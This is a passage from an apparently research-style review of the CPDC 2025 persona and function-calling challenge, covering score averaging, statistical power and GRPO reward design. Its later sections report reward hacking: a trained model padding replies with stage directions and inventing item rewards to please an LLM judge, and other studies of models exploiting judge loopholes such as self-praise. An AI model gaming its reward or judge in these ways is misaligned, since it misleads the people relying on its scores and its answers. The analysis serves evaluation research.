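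Much of this can't hurt the dialogue. Code that corrects a function call after the model has written it doesn't change the character's voice, and it may improve the reply by supplying the right information. Dropping an irrelevant function also frees space for the persona. The bundle also included hand-written prompts for each task, and Huang and colleagues do not report how much each part contributed, so the Task 2 gains may come mostly from the new dialogue prompt. But the full bundle raised both scores on three models, so on those models better function calls did not have to make the dialogue worse. When Huang and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models with GRPO, Task 1 rose by another 0.06 to 0.08 and Task 2 fell by 0.01 in both cases, much as it did with Wang and colleagues' adapter.

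Buakhaw and colleagues tried to reduce overacting. In the organisers' baseline, the model often focused on the fantasy setting and neglected what the player had asked. Buakhaw's team prompted the model to be brief and natural, avoid exaggerated role-play, and admit when it was unsure. They named their method after Ned Flanders, a character in *The Simpsons* who began as a kind, religious neighbour and became a religious caricature.

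The gains from this prompt alone are small, and they may have little to do with function calls. The prompt is for the step that writes the reply, and half of the Task 1 score is the reply's BLEURT rating. If plainer wording raised BLEURT by about 0.03 on both sets of conversations, that would explain nearly all of the gain in both tasks. The prompt is still good evidence that less theatrical acting can raise the dialogue score without lowering the other one.

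Their best prompt gives stronger evidence on function calls. It also leaves out the description of the game world and adds two turns of sample dialogue. On the training conversations, the share of turns with exactly the right function names rose from 0.622 to 0.714, and the share with exactly the right arguments from 0.226 to 0.359. The Task 2 score on the leaderboard stayed 0.017 above the baseline.

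Buakhaw and colleagues nevertheless conclude that persona and function calls are hard to balance, and that methods which improved one sometimes hurt the other. Their main evidence is a system called RAG+Refine, which retrieves similar conversations from a collection, drafts a reply, and rewrites the draft to match the tone and length of the reference replies it found. It scored 0.522 on Task 1 and 0.549 on Task 2, while their untrained Qwen3-8B scored 0.449 and 0.587. This comparison may mix two models, because their results table lists RAG+Refine under Qwen3-14B, while their text describes it as an improvement to Qwen3-8B. If the table is right, the loss on Task 2 could be nearly 0.05 or only about 0.01, because the untrained Qwen3-14B scored 0.595 in Wang and colleagues' tests and 0.56 in Huang and colleagues'. A version of Qwen3-14B that Buakhaw and colleagues fine-tuned beat RAG+Refine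 on both tasks, with 0.590 and 0.606.

They also found that asking gpt-4o-mini to reason step by step made its function arguments less accurate, while a measure of similarity in meaning went up. For Task 1, they define that measure as a comparison between function calls, so the result isn't evidence that better role-play hurt the arguments.

### Conversation and function calls in one model

Outside the challenge, *Can a Single Model Master Both Multi-turn Conversations and Tool Use?* (Acikgoz, Greer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that are good at calling functions are also good at holding a conversation. It used MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about tasks such as booking a hotel, and two function-calling benchmarks, API-Bank and BFCL. Four existing models trained for function calls or agent work completed between 9.5% and 23.5% of the MultiWOZ tasks, while GPT-4o completed 75.5%.

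That doesn't mean function-call training damaged their conversation. One of the four, ToolACE, was trained from Llama-3.1-8B, which completed 19.9% of the tasks. ToolACE completed 18.0%, and it was better than the original at keeping track of what the user wanted. Its weakness at completing tasks was mostly there before the training. The training did seem to damage function calling across several turns of conversation, where BFCL accuracy fell from 10.25% to 0.88%. The overall BFCL score still rose from 49.8% to 52.6%.

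Acikgoz and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of exercises in tracking what a user wants, function calls, and whole conversations that include function calls. They repeated the training, leaving out each kind of data in turn. In the results below, "tracking" is the share of turns on which the model got all the user's requirements right, the API-Bank column is a word-overlap score, and the other columns are percentages.

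| Training data | MultiWOZ tasks completed | MultiWOZ tracking | API-Bank | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 19.9 | 26.3 | 72.7 | 49.8 |
| No function calls | 46.0 | 28.5 | 45.5 | 35.4 |
| No tracking exercises | 42.0 | 19.4 | 92.7 | 54.1 |
| No conversations with calls | 50.0 | 34.5 | 91.3 | 56.6 |
| All three | 51.6 | 30.4 | 92.8 | 53.7 |

Training without the function calls made the model far better at completing conversations and far worse at calling functions. Training without the tracking exercises improved its function calls, but its tracking fell below that of the original model. When the training included all three kinds of data, every score in the table rose above the starting point. The losses in the second and third rows therefore came from gaps in the training data.

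They got this result with a single adapter trained on the whole mixture at once, a setup close to the one that failed for Nuriyev. The amount of training may explain the difference. They trained for about eight hours on eight H100 graphics cards, while Nuriyev trained for one to two hours on a single, older A100.

The abilities may still compete to some extent. Leaving out the whole conversations gave better tracking and a higher BFCL score than the full mixture, so no mixture was best at everything. The fully trained 8-billion-parameter model also scored lower than the original on BFCL's multi-turn calls, with 7.00% against 10.25%. The same training raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score from 7.25% to 26.25%, which suggests that the loss depends on the size or quality of the base model. None of these benchmarks measures persona, so a model could do well on all of them and still fail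 to stay in character.

### What a persona can cost

The persona studies come from chatbot research, and most measure accuracy without any function calls. They still matter here because a shopkeeper has to report lookup results truthfully.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested one personality trait, warmth. They fine-tuned five models on real conversations between people and chatbots in which the chatbot's answers had been rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions with checkable answers on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, and 11 points more often when the user stated a false belief along with the question.

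To test whether fine-tuning of any kind would cause the loss, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on the knowledge test. A developer who checked only those tests would have missed most of the loss.

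Prompts alone can have a similar effect. In the 2025 preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and colleagues prompted two of the original models with the same instructions to be warm. Accuracy dropped by less than with fine-tuning, and less consistently. In the worst cases, where the user stated a false belief, it still dropped by 12 to 14 points.

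Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in human writing a warm tone often goes together with not contradicting people, so a model that learns to sound warm also learns to avoid contradiction. If they are right, this drawback of warmth training may come partly from the training examples, and better examples could reduce it. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, examine this question for a related drawback, weaker resistance to harmful requests. They use training data that pairs disagreeable users with warm replies.

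In a game, a shopkeeper could look up the right price, then agree with a friendly player who remembers it wrong, and still get a perfect Function score. The study doesn't show that every persona has this problem. The cold style had little or none of it, so a blunt blacksmith may be less likely to make this mistake than a kindly one.

Two papers from 2026 test personas that come only from a prompt. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* finds that telling a model to act as an expert lowers its accuracy on multiple-choice questions in every subject group, with the shortest persona doing the least harm. The size and direction of the effects depend on the model, the task and the persona's position in the prompt. The proposed remedy is to apply a persona only to requests where it helps, similar to how Nuriyev's system sends different turns to different components.

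*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares answers to real users' role-play requests with and without the persona. With personas, models gave deeper expert content and followed procedures more closely, but they followed strict instructions less well and added more unsupported specifics. Both problems matter for function calls, because one wrong argument name can make a call fail and an unsupported detail in an argument can name an item the shop doesn't stock. This is a good reason to keep the persona out of the step that chooses functions, but not out of the reply.

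### The limits that remain

On this evidence, most of the dialogue losses in CPDC 2025 came from how teams built their systems. A prompt rule fixed much of the problem of models talking before calling functions. Overloaded prompts and shared adapters also have known remedies, though the reports give few figures for how much dialogue quality separate adapters recovered. Small drops after function-call training appeared in Wang and colleagues' system and in both of Huang and colleagues' Qwen models. These are harder to classify because no team reports a test that would distinguish interference from needless calls.

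Some of the conflicts are real under the challenge's rules, including the one created by the seven-second limit. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.498 on Task 1, the best of the ten models Wang and colleagues tried. But their system used one model for both tasks, and Qwen3-30B-A3B was too slow to write the Task 2 replies in time, so they had to give it up. Nuriyev switched off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning because it was also too slow. A longer time limit would remove this conflict. A second, faster model for the replies might too, if both models fitted on the graphics card.

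The 2,000-token limit in the API track also forces a trade-off between function calling and dialogue. Once a team has removed everything useless from the prompt, any further space for function descriptions has to come from the persona or the conversation. Huang and colleagues' code cuts hobbies first, so the guild receptionist Zara could lose the mention of jogging that made her reply about the weather sound like her. A larger limit would let teams add more function descriptions before having to make such cuts.

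Model size probably matters too. Guo and colleagues found that the benefit of dividing the turn into steps with separate adapters shrank from 6.9 points on their smallest model to 4.5 on their largest. Acikgoz and colleagues saw a loss in multi-turn function calls at 8 billion parameters but a large gain at 70 billion. Both results suggest that stronger models have less trouble doing several things at once, so the trade-offs that teams saw with gpt-4o-mini and Qwen3-14B may be smaller in current models. However, neither study tested persona, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth lowered accuracy in all five of their models, including GPT-4o.

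Engineering can't help when the character and the task require different behaviour. A forgetful innkeeper shouldn't know every price, and a merchant who distrusts strangers might refuse to show the best sword. An agent that plays these parts well will sometimes skip a call that the reference answer contains, or make the call and withhold the result from the player. The challenge mostly avoided this problem by casting its characters as merchants and receptionists, whose role includes serving the player.

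## How an average conceals a loss in one ability

Because the Task 3 score weights Task 1 (function calling) and Task 2 (dialogue) equally, it rises whenever one task gains more than the other loses. Someone who sees only that the average rose from 0.60 to 0.62 can't tell whether both tasks improved by 0.02 or Task 1 rose by 0.10 and Task 2 fell by 0.06.

The average doesn't guarantee much about either task. No score can exceed 1, so an average of M means only that each task scored at least 2M − 1. Ruangtanusak and colleagues' best prompt averaged 0.571, which guarantees a score of only 0.142 on each task.

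Small hidden losses were also common across their five prompts. The overall score rose at each of the four steps from the organisers' baseline to the rule-based prompt, but one of the two task scores fell each time. Task 2 fell three times, by 0.002 to 0.004, and Task 1 fell once, by 0.003. All four drops may be noise. Readers can see them only because the team published the task scores with the overall score.

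A developer who cares about dialogue can learn very little from a rise in the average, because Task 2 has a low effective weight. Suppose that changes to an agent shift the two task scores independently, are as likely to help as to hurt, and follow a normal distribution. If the shifts are equally large on both tasks, there is a 25% chance that Task 2 got worse when the average rises. If the Task 1 shifts are typically k times as large, the chance is arctan(k)/180°. The Task 1 scores of Ruangtanusak and colleagues cover a range four times as wide as their Task 2 scores, and with k = 4 the chance is 42%, compared with 50% if the developer knew nothing about the average.

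### Tidy conversations and finished tasks

In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) scored conversation quality and task success separately on the same dialogues, so readers can see what an average of the two would hide. Their benchmark has 2,620 problems and draws on 11,004 functions from online services such as sports databases and phone catalogues. Each problem opens with a vague request. In one, the user has heard about a big game and asks when it is, without saying they mean the Los Angeles Lakers in October. The agent must ask for the missing details, call the right functions and then handle two follow-up requests. A language model plays the user, and the functions return stored or simulated results.

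Nine models attempted all the problems, and an LLM judge scored each dialogue in two ways. For the rubric, it rated consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability from 0 to 1. For task success, it judged whether the agent fully met the user's need on each of the three requests. The last column below is the plain average of the two results, which Gholami and colleagues do not compute.

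| Model | Rubric | Requests resolved | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.809 | 69.6% | 0.753 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.759 | 67.5% | 0.717 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.740 | 64.5% | 0.693 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.817 | 56.3% | 0.690 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.685 | 67.9% | 0.682 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.709 | 61.0% | 0.660 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.683 | 60.9% | 0.646 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.693 | 55.2% | 0.623 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.646 | 57.0% | 0.608 |

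Even Opus 4.8 resolved all three requests in only 39.8% of its dialogues. The rubric and task-success rankings have a correlation of 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order. GPT-5.4-mini ranks first on the rubric and second-to-last on task success, while GLM-5.2 ranks seventh on the rubric and second on task success. Weighting the two scores equally puts GPT-5.4-mini slightly ahead, although GLM-5.2 resolves nearly 12 more requests per hundred.

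The correlation of 0.23 is less reliable than it seems, because it comes from only nine models and one of them, GPT-5.4-mini, accounts for much of the mismatch. Without that model, the correlation is 0.64. The rubric is a rough guide to task success for the other eight models and a very bad one for GPT-5.4-mini. This is still a problem for anyone who uses an average as a target, since optimising one component can easily produce a model that is strong in one ability and weak in the other.

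To see where GPT-5.4-mini's rubric score comes from, one can take the gap between the best and worst model on each aspect and multiply it by the aspect's weight:

| Aspect | Weight | Lowest and highest score | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.20 | 0.433, 0.696 | 0.053 |
| Correctness | 0.30 | 0.708, 0.866 | 0.047 |
| Relevance | 0.20 | 0.581, 0.788 | 0.041 |
| Adaptability | 0.10 | 0.569, 0.908 | 0.034 |
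| Consistency | 0.20 | 0.836, 0.924 | 0.018 |

Gholami and colleagues call efficiency the largest source of differences in the total, and it narrowly comes first here. By effective weight, correctness is level with it, at 29% against 28%. But efficiency decides first place. GPT-5.4-mini beats Opus 4.8 by 0.008 on the rubric, and its advantage in efficiency adds 0.018, so Opus 4.8 would have won if the two had been equally efficient.

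This rubric measures efficiency by how few function calls and turns an agent uses, so an agent that gives up early counts as efficient. GPT-5.4-mini made 3.6 function calls per dialogue, the fewest of the nine, while GLM-5.2 made 17.4, the most. GPT-5.4-mini called no function on 28.3% of opening requests, and it resolved only 44.3% of those requests.

In one problem, the user wants to know about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the phone database returns a list of brands that stops at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini fetched the list, found no Samsung and gave up on all three of the user's requests, yet scored 0.925 on the rubric. Opus 4.8 tried more lookups, told the user that the database was unreliable and described the phone from its own knowledge. It succeeded on all three requests but scored 0.600 on the rubric. Gholami and colleagues do not say which agent behaved better, and a shop might well prefer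 an agent that never goes beyond its data. This was not an isolated case, since GPT-5.4-mini scored at least 0.9 on the rubric and failed every request in 63 dialogues.

The task-success figure is also an average, taken over three requests, and it hides a difference between models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini resolved almost the same share of requests overall, 57.0% and 56.3%. But GPT-4o-mini fell from 65.2% on the first request to 50.3% on the last, while GPT-5.4-mini fell only from 57.6% to 55.5%.

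Some of these numbers depend on a judge model, GPT-OSS, which makes mistakes and is also one of the nine models tested. Gholami and colleagues measured its agreement with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.68 for task success and 0.53 for the rubric, so errors in judging may explain part of the mismatch between the rankings. The judge is also given only the function results for the current request. In one dialogue, it failed Gemma 4 for inventing wallet balances that a lookup for the previous request had returned. This may account for some of the decline on follow-up requests, but Gholami and colleagues do not know how much.

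The main limitation of *ToolTurns* for CPDC 2025 is that its rubric covers how the agent used its tools, but not how well it played a persona. *ToolTurns* is good evidence that tidy tool use and task completion can diverge, but it provides no evidence about whether the same is true of persona acting and task completion.

### A warning number for averages

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a measure called Harmony, which benchmark makers would publish next to an average score to show how well the average represents the parts. Its example is a biology benchmark with too many questions from one branch, where a model that is strong only in that branch will look good at biology in general.

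Suppose a benchmark has k parts. Part i contains a share wᵢ of the questions, and the model scores sᵢ on it, so the average is μ = Σ wᵢsᵢ. Each part first receives a value for how close its score is to the average:

Kᵢ = exp(−((sᵢ − μ)/b)²).

The bandwidth b controls how fast this value falls with distance. It depends on the spread of the scores and is never less than 0.02. Weighting by size and rescaling then gives shares that add up to 1,

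pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼKⱼ,

and Harmony is their normalised entropy,

H = −(1/log k) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

H is 1 when all the shares are equal and close to 0 when one part's share is nearly the whole. A low value can mean that a few parts supply most of the questions, or that the model's scores on many parts are far from its average. In both cases the average poorly summarizes what the model can do.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 models from five families. They grouped questions for which a model produced similar probabilities over the possible answers, rather than relying on subject labels. To test whether low Harmony matters in practice, they removed overly similar questions, taking out more where Harmony was low. Accuracy often shifted significantly on benchmarks with low Harmony but hardly changed on those with high Harmony. BoolQ, a set of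 yes-or-no questions, was comparatively stable, but PubMedQA, which covers medical research, was not. A model's average on PubMedQA therefore depends a good deal on which kinds of question the benchmark's makers included most often.

Harmony would not have helped with Task 3, however. When a benchmark has two equally weighted parts, the average is halfway between their scores, so both scores are equally far from it, both shares are one half, and H is 1. An agent that scored 1 on Task 1 and 0 on Task 2 would get perfect Harmony.

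The measure does react if one uses the four components of Task 3 instead. Scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 give H = 0.79, but so do scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, because an unusually high score affects H in the same way as an unusually low one. With only two or four components, it is simpler to print the scores. Uzunoğlu and colleagues argue that a single number makes benchmarks easier to compare than a list of scores for every part, which is fair when there are up to 20 parts, as in their study.

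### Losses too small to detect

Even when the component scores are printed, each one is noisy because it is estimated from a limited number of test conversations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a power analysis, which calculates how many test items a comparison needs to detect a difference of a given size.

Suppose that dialogue scores have a standard deviation σ of 0.15 from one dialogue to the next, and a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of δ at the usual 5% significance level. If the old and new versions of the agent answer separate sets of dialogues, each version needs

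n = 2σ²(1.960 + 0.842)² / δ².

For a fall of 0.01, that is about 3,500 dialogues per version. The number drops if both versions answer the same dialogues, because a hard dialogue then pulls both scores down and the difference between them varies less. With a correlation of ρ between the two versions' scores, the requirement is

n = 2σ²(1 − ρ)(1.960 + 0.842)² / δ²,

or about 700 dialogues when ρ is 0.8. The values of σ and ρ here are guesses. If the standard deviation were 0.30, both numbers would be four times as large.

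Wang and colleagues saw the Task 2 score drop by 0.007 after training on function calls. Detecting a drop that small would take about 1,400 shared dialogues. The paper does not state how many conversations the test set had, but the training set had 40 per task. A test of that size could reliably detect only a drop of about 0.042 or more, six times the one observed.

Counting individual turns instead of conversations makes the sample look bigger than it is, because turns in one conversation share a character and a topic. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem, where several prompts paraphrase the same question, by resampling whole questions. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A team that planned its test around such a standard error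 would need roughly three to six times as many dialogues as it thought.

A small edit to an agent's prompt is also easier to assess than a switch to another model, because it changes fewer answers. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, explains why for answers that are either right or wrong. Items that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't show which version is better. If exactly one version is right on a share d of n items, the smallest difference that the test reliably detects is about 2.8 × √(d/n). With 1,000 function calls, that is 2 percentage points if d is 5% and 4 points if d is 20%.

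The loss is even harder to detect in the composite. A fall of 0.01 in one task lowers the composite by only 0.005, and although the composite is less noisy than a single task, the difference is too small to make up for the smaller fall. If the two tasks are equally noisy and use separate conversations, a team would need twice as many conversations on each task to detect the fall in the composite as it would to detect it in the task's own score, even if the other task's true score stayed the same.

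None of the six team reports gives error bars for its challenge scores (Wang and colleagues; Huang and colleagues; Nuriyev; Buakhaw and colleagues; Ruangtanusak and colleagues; Minari and colleagues). The teams had some excuse, since the test conversations were private and, according to Huang and colleagues, submissions were limited. Repeat runs of the same agent would have used up chances to try a better one. AIcrowd ran every entry, so it was in a better position to estimate the noise.

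### Summed rewards in training

Averaging can hide a loss from the training process as well as from people. GRPO, the method Huang and colleagues used, reinforces each answer in a group according to its advantage,

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

where r is the answer's reward. When there are two rewards, developers usually add them up first. For Task 3, Huang and colleagues gave the function-call reward and the dialogue reward a weight of 0.5 each and compared five answers at a time. An answer with a perfect function reward of 1.0 and a dialogue reward of 0.4 gets a total of 0.7. So does an answer with 0.8 and 0.6, and GRPO treats the two as equally good.

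*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write image captions, proves in general that when rewards are combined into a weighted sum, the update depends only on that sum and not on how an answer traded one reward for another.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out a further loss of information. Take two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, so an answer that does both jobs gets no more credit than an answer that does one. The team, at the chip maker NVIDIA, proposes to normalise each reward separately and add the results afterwards. With this method, GDPO, the advantages in the second case become −1.41 and 1.41. (A later step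 rescales them across the whole batch.)

GDPO can also distinguish between some mixtures of the two abilities. Suppose a model playing a shopkeeper gives four answers. The first is in character but makes the wrong call, the second and third make the right call but aren't in character, and the fourth fails at both. GRPO gives each of the first three an advantage of 0.50. GDPO gives the first 0.63 and the next two 0.37 each, because fewer answers in this group were in character than made the right call.

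GDPO doesn't work for every mixture of rewards. Liu and colleagues describe a group of three answers in which two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. They write that GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel exactly, so all three answers get zero advantage, as they do under GRPO.

They tested the method on function calls with two small Qwen2.5 models. One reward was for correct calls and the other for following the required output format. The results are averages over five training runs, with accuracy measured on the BFCL benchmark:

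| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO beats GRPO on both measures for both models, though the gains are modest. The reward for correct calls ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correct calls could dominate the plain sum. Normalising the rewards separately removes that imbalance, which may account for part of the improvement. The most alarming result is in the third row, where the model's accuracy rose by 11 points while it lost what little ability it had to follow the format. A developer watching only the summed reward could have thought the run had succeeded.

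In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics with two conflicting rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short is easier than getting them right, and under both GRPO and GDPO a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while its correctness dropped. GRPO training raised the share of answers that a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, kept within the limit on the AIME mathematics contest from 14.4% to 97.9%, but its accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. The average of the two measures rose from 35% to 74% even though the model got worse at mathematics. With GDPO, accuracy fell less, to 53.1%.

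Changing the weights did little to help. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers barely changed, and it rose clearly only at 0.25. Similarly, a model may still learn function calls first even if dialogue has twice the weight, if the reward for function calls is easier to earn.

However, adding the rewards together was probably not the main reason Huang and colleagues' training failed to improve dialogue. Their model had already learned to get high scores from the judge that supplied the dialogue reward. GDPO would have preserved more of that judge's signal, but the signal was a poor guide to the official dialogue score.

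## How the dialogue score can be raised without better dialogue

Huang and colleagues built their own score so they could test their dialogue without using up their limited leaderboard submissions. They prompted GPT-4o to mark replies from 0 to 5, and used the same kind of judge for the reward when training Qwen3 models with GRPO. The rewards rose steadily during training, but the official Task 2 score did not.

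### What the training rewarded

The judge's prompt has four criteria: whether the reply suits the situation and moves the quest along, whether the character is believable and engaging, whether the character stays true to the persona, and whether the reply is coherent. The judge returns a single mark s, and the dialogue reward is s/5. Task 3 weights dialogue and function calls equally, so the combined reward is r = 0.5 r_f + 0.5 (s/5), where r_f runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the predicted function calls match the reference.

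The trained Qwen3-8B had an 85.4% win rate against the original model under this kind of judge, but the official Task 2 score fell from 0.61 to 0.60. Training with GRPO did improve the Task 1 score, where a program can check the function calls against a reference, so the problem with dialogue was probably the judge's scores rather than GRPO itself.

Huang and colleagues do not say whether the model in the 85.4% comparison was trained on the dialogue reward alone or on the combined reward, or whether it is the same model that scored 0.60. The model that scored 0.60 used the team's improved prompts, which had already raised the official score before any training. If the trained model in the comparison had those prompts and the original model did not, part of the 85.4% reflects a real improvement. Huang and colleagues also write that the judge received the reference reply, but the prompt in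 the appendix doesn't mention one.

In the team's published example, a player asks what the guild's quests pay, and whether the reward is money, rare items or weapons. The reference reply explains in 31 words that the guild offers no special items but pays in gold. The untrained Qwen3-8B takes 60 words to say that the reward is mainly gold and that the guild itself does not hand out weapons or items.

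The trained model's reply is about 180 words long, and about a quarter of it is stage directions, such as "Zara's eyes twinkle with a warm, encouraging light" and a later one in which Zara steps forward and lays a hand on the desk. Zara also promises that a dangerous quest may earn the player a unique weapon or a magic item, often made by the guild's own artisans. A player who believes this may risk a hard quest for a prize that doesn't exist.

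The training seems to have made this response less accurate as well as longer, since the untrained model had the main fact right. The gestures may also be out of character, because Zara is shy if she is the same Zara as the receptionist in the challenge data. This is only one example, though, and the team chose it to illustrate the problem.

Under the judge's prompt, a reply earns a 5 if it is "immersive, rich, convincingly in character" and a 3 if it "lacks depth". No criterion directly covers whether statements about the game are true. The persona criterion covers the character's knowledge, but a judge without the reference reply might be unable to check what the guild pays. A short, correct answer about gold therefore looks mediocre under these rules.

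Huang and colleagues attribute the higher dialogue score to the judge's preference for game vocabulary and vivid description. A general preference for length is a less likely cause. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judge models on pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. Three, including a Llama model, favoured the padded answer, Claude favoured the shorter one, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. The same prompt could therefore produce a different bias with a different judge.

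### How a model finds a judge's weakness

A weakness in a judge affects training only if the model produces something that exploits it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured this with a small Qwen model that learned mathematics by GRPO with an LLM judge as its only source of reward. They looked at worthless answers that judges sometimes accept, such as a lone bracket. Suppose a share p of the model's answers follow a certain pattern, and the judge wrongly accepts that pattern with probability q. If the model writes N answers per training step, the pattern earns

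N · p · q

rewards per step, which Lyu and colleagues call its exposure. In all 12 of the main runs where the model exploited the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6.

The base model hardly ever wrote such answers (19 times in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its earlier training data. Stage directions probably don't need to be added, because models that play characters often write them already. If one reply in ten contained a stage direction, 41% of Huang and colleagues' groups of five replies would include at least one, and GRPO would reinforce it whenever the judge scored that reply above the group's average.

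How soon a model exploits a judge's weakness may depend on how often the feature the judge favours appears in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases by adding 0.5 to its score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise. They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO. In six of the eight set-ups, the biased score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The model tended to exploit a feature sooner if good answers already had it early in training. The earliest case began at step 68 and the latest, a self-praise bias, at step 478. Vivid detail often accompanies good acting, so a model would probably discover it early.

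The closest parallel to Huang and colleagues' experiment uses everyday conversation. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-3B to predict what a person would say next. The judge, which was the same model before training, scored each prediction on how similar its meaning was to the person's real reply and on whether it included all the information in that reply. The total score, out of 2, rose to about 1.4, or 1.8 if the model could reason before answering.

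Two human annotators then chose between the models' replies and the real ones, without knowing which was which. They preferred the untrained model's replies in 36.5% of comparisons. They never preferred the replies of the models trained on the judge's marks, which were long and overeager, with needless affirmations and side details. Ordinary fine-tuning on the real replies raised the win rate to 47.25%, close to the 50% that would indicate no preference.

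This judge did have the reference reply, so supplying one is not enough to prevent gaming. One of its two criteria rewards a reply for containing everything in the reference, which a long reply can do while adding a great deal that no person would say. Training also exposed a weakness in Huang and colleagues' judge, which was probably much larger, though a larger judge might still have been harder to game here.

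### Why the official score didn't rise

The training gamed the team's private judge. The official Task 2 score was not part of the reward, so it could act as an independent check. Without it, Huang and colleagues would have had little reason to doubt the model unless they read its replies.

This doesn't show that the official score is hard to game, because nobody trained a model directly against it. Huang and colleagues also report only the total, so changes in its two halves, BLEURT and the LLM judge's CPDC score, may have offset each other. If the CPDC score rose by 0.06 and BLEURT fell by 0.08, the Task 2 score would also fall by 0.01. Long, theatrical replies could plausibly have this effect, since they resemble the short references less but may get higher scores from the judge. According to Wang and colleagues, human judges ranked Huang's team's Task 3 entry in the GPU track first for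 dialogue, but Huang and colleagues don't say whether that entry used the dialogue reward.

A second measure is much less useful if it has the same weakness as the first. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiment, the model that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bias. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that relies on an LLM judge, the self-praising model scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5, so a team that used Arena-Hard as its check would have picked the wrong model. They suggest that the model's new habits also suited Arena-Hard's judge.

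Agreement between two judges is weak evidence for the same reason. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, had LLMs decide whether an article supported its summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same answer 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. But an older model trained on human ratings for this task matched the human ratings better than any of the LLMs did. The two LLMs may have relied on the same clues. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics face the same spurious correlations, so the people who build them should share methods, but that one should not replace the other. If the reward and the metric were identical, no one could use the metric to detect that training had exploited it.

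### Training on replies from commercial models

Wang and colleagues' synthetic replies are a harder case, because the official score itself went up. The team gave three commercial models the player's lines from the Task 2 training conversations one at a time, so that each new NPC reply followed the commercial model's own earlier ones. This worked better than giving the model the whole original conversation. The adapters trained on the original and new replies scored as follows:

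| Source of the training replies | Task 2 score |
|---|---|
| Organisers' original replies | 0.587 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.607 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.608 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.611 |
| All three, with the adapters averaged | 0.615 |

Perhaps the commercial models wrote better dialogue than the organisers had supplied, and Qwen3-14B learned from it. Or perhaps it learned a polished style that the official metrics favour, while players would have noticed no improvement. The score can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be partly true. The rise may also be partly a recovery, since Qwen3-14B had scored 0.595 without any training in the first round. (The two rounds may not be comparable.)

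The separate BLEURT and CPDC scores would help show where the gain came from. If the test references were written in the same style as the organisers' training replies, imitating a commercial model should make an agent's wording less like the references. In that case, most of the gain probably came from the LLM judge. If all of it did, the judge's average mark rose by about 0.22 on its five-point scale. A gain from the judge would make a shared style more suspicious, but the new replies might still have been better.

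A judge may also favour a model that learned from its relatives. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3 write training answers for smaller "student" models, then used the same three as judges. Let W_AB be the win rate that judge B gives to the student of model A. The leakage score for models A and B is

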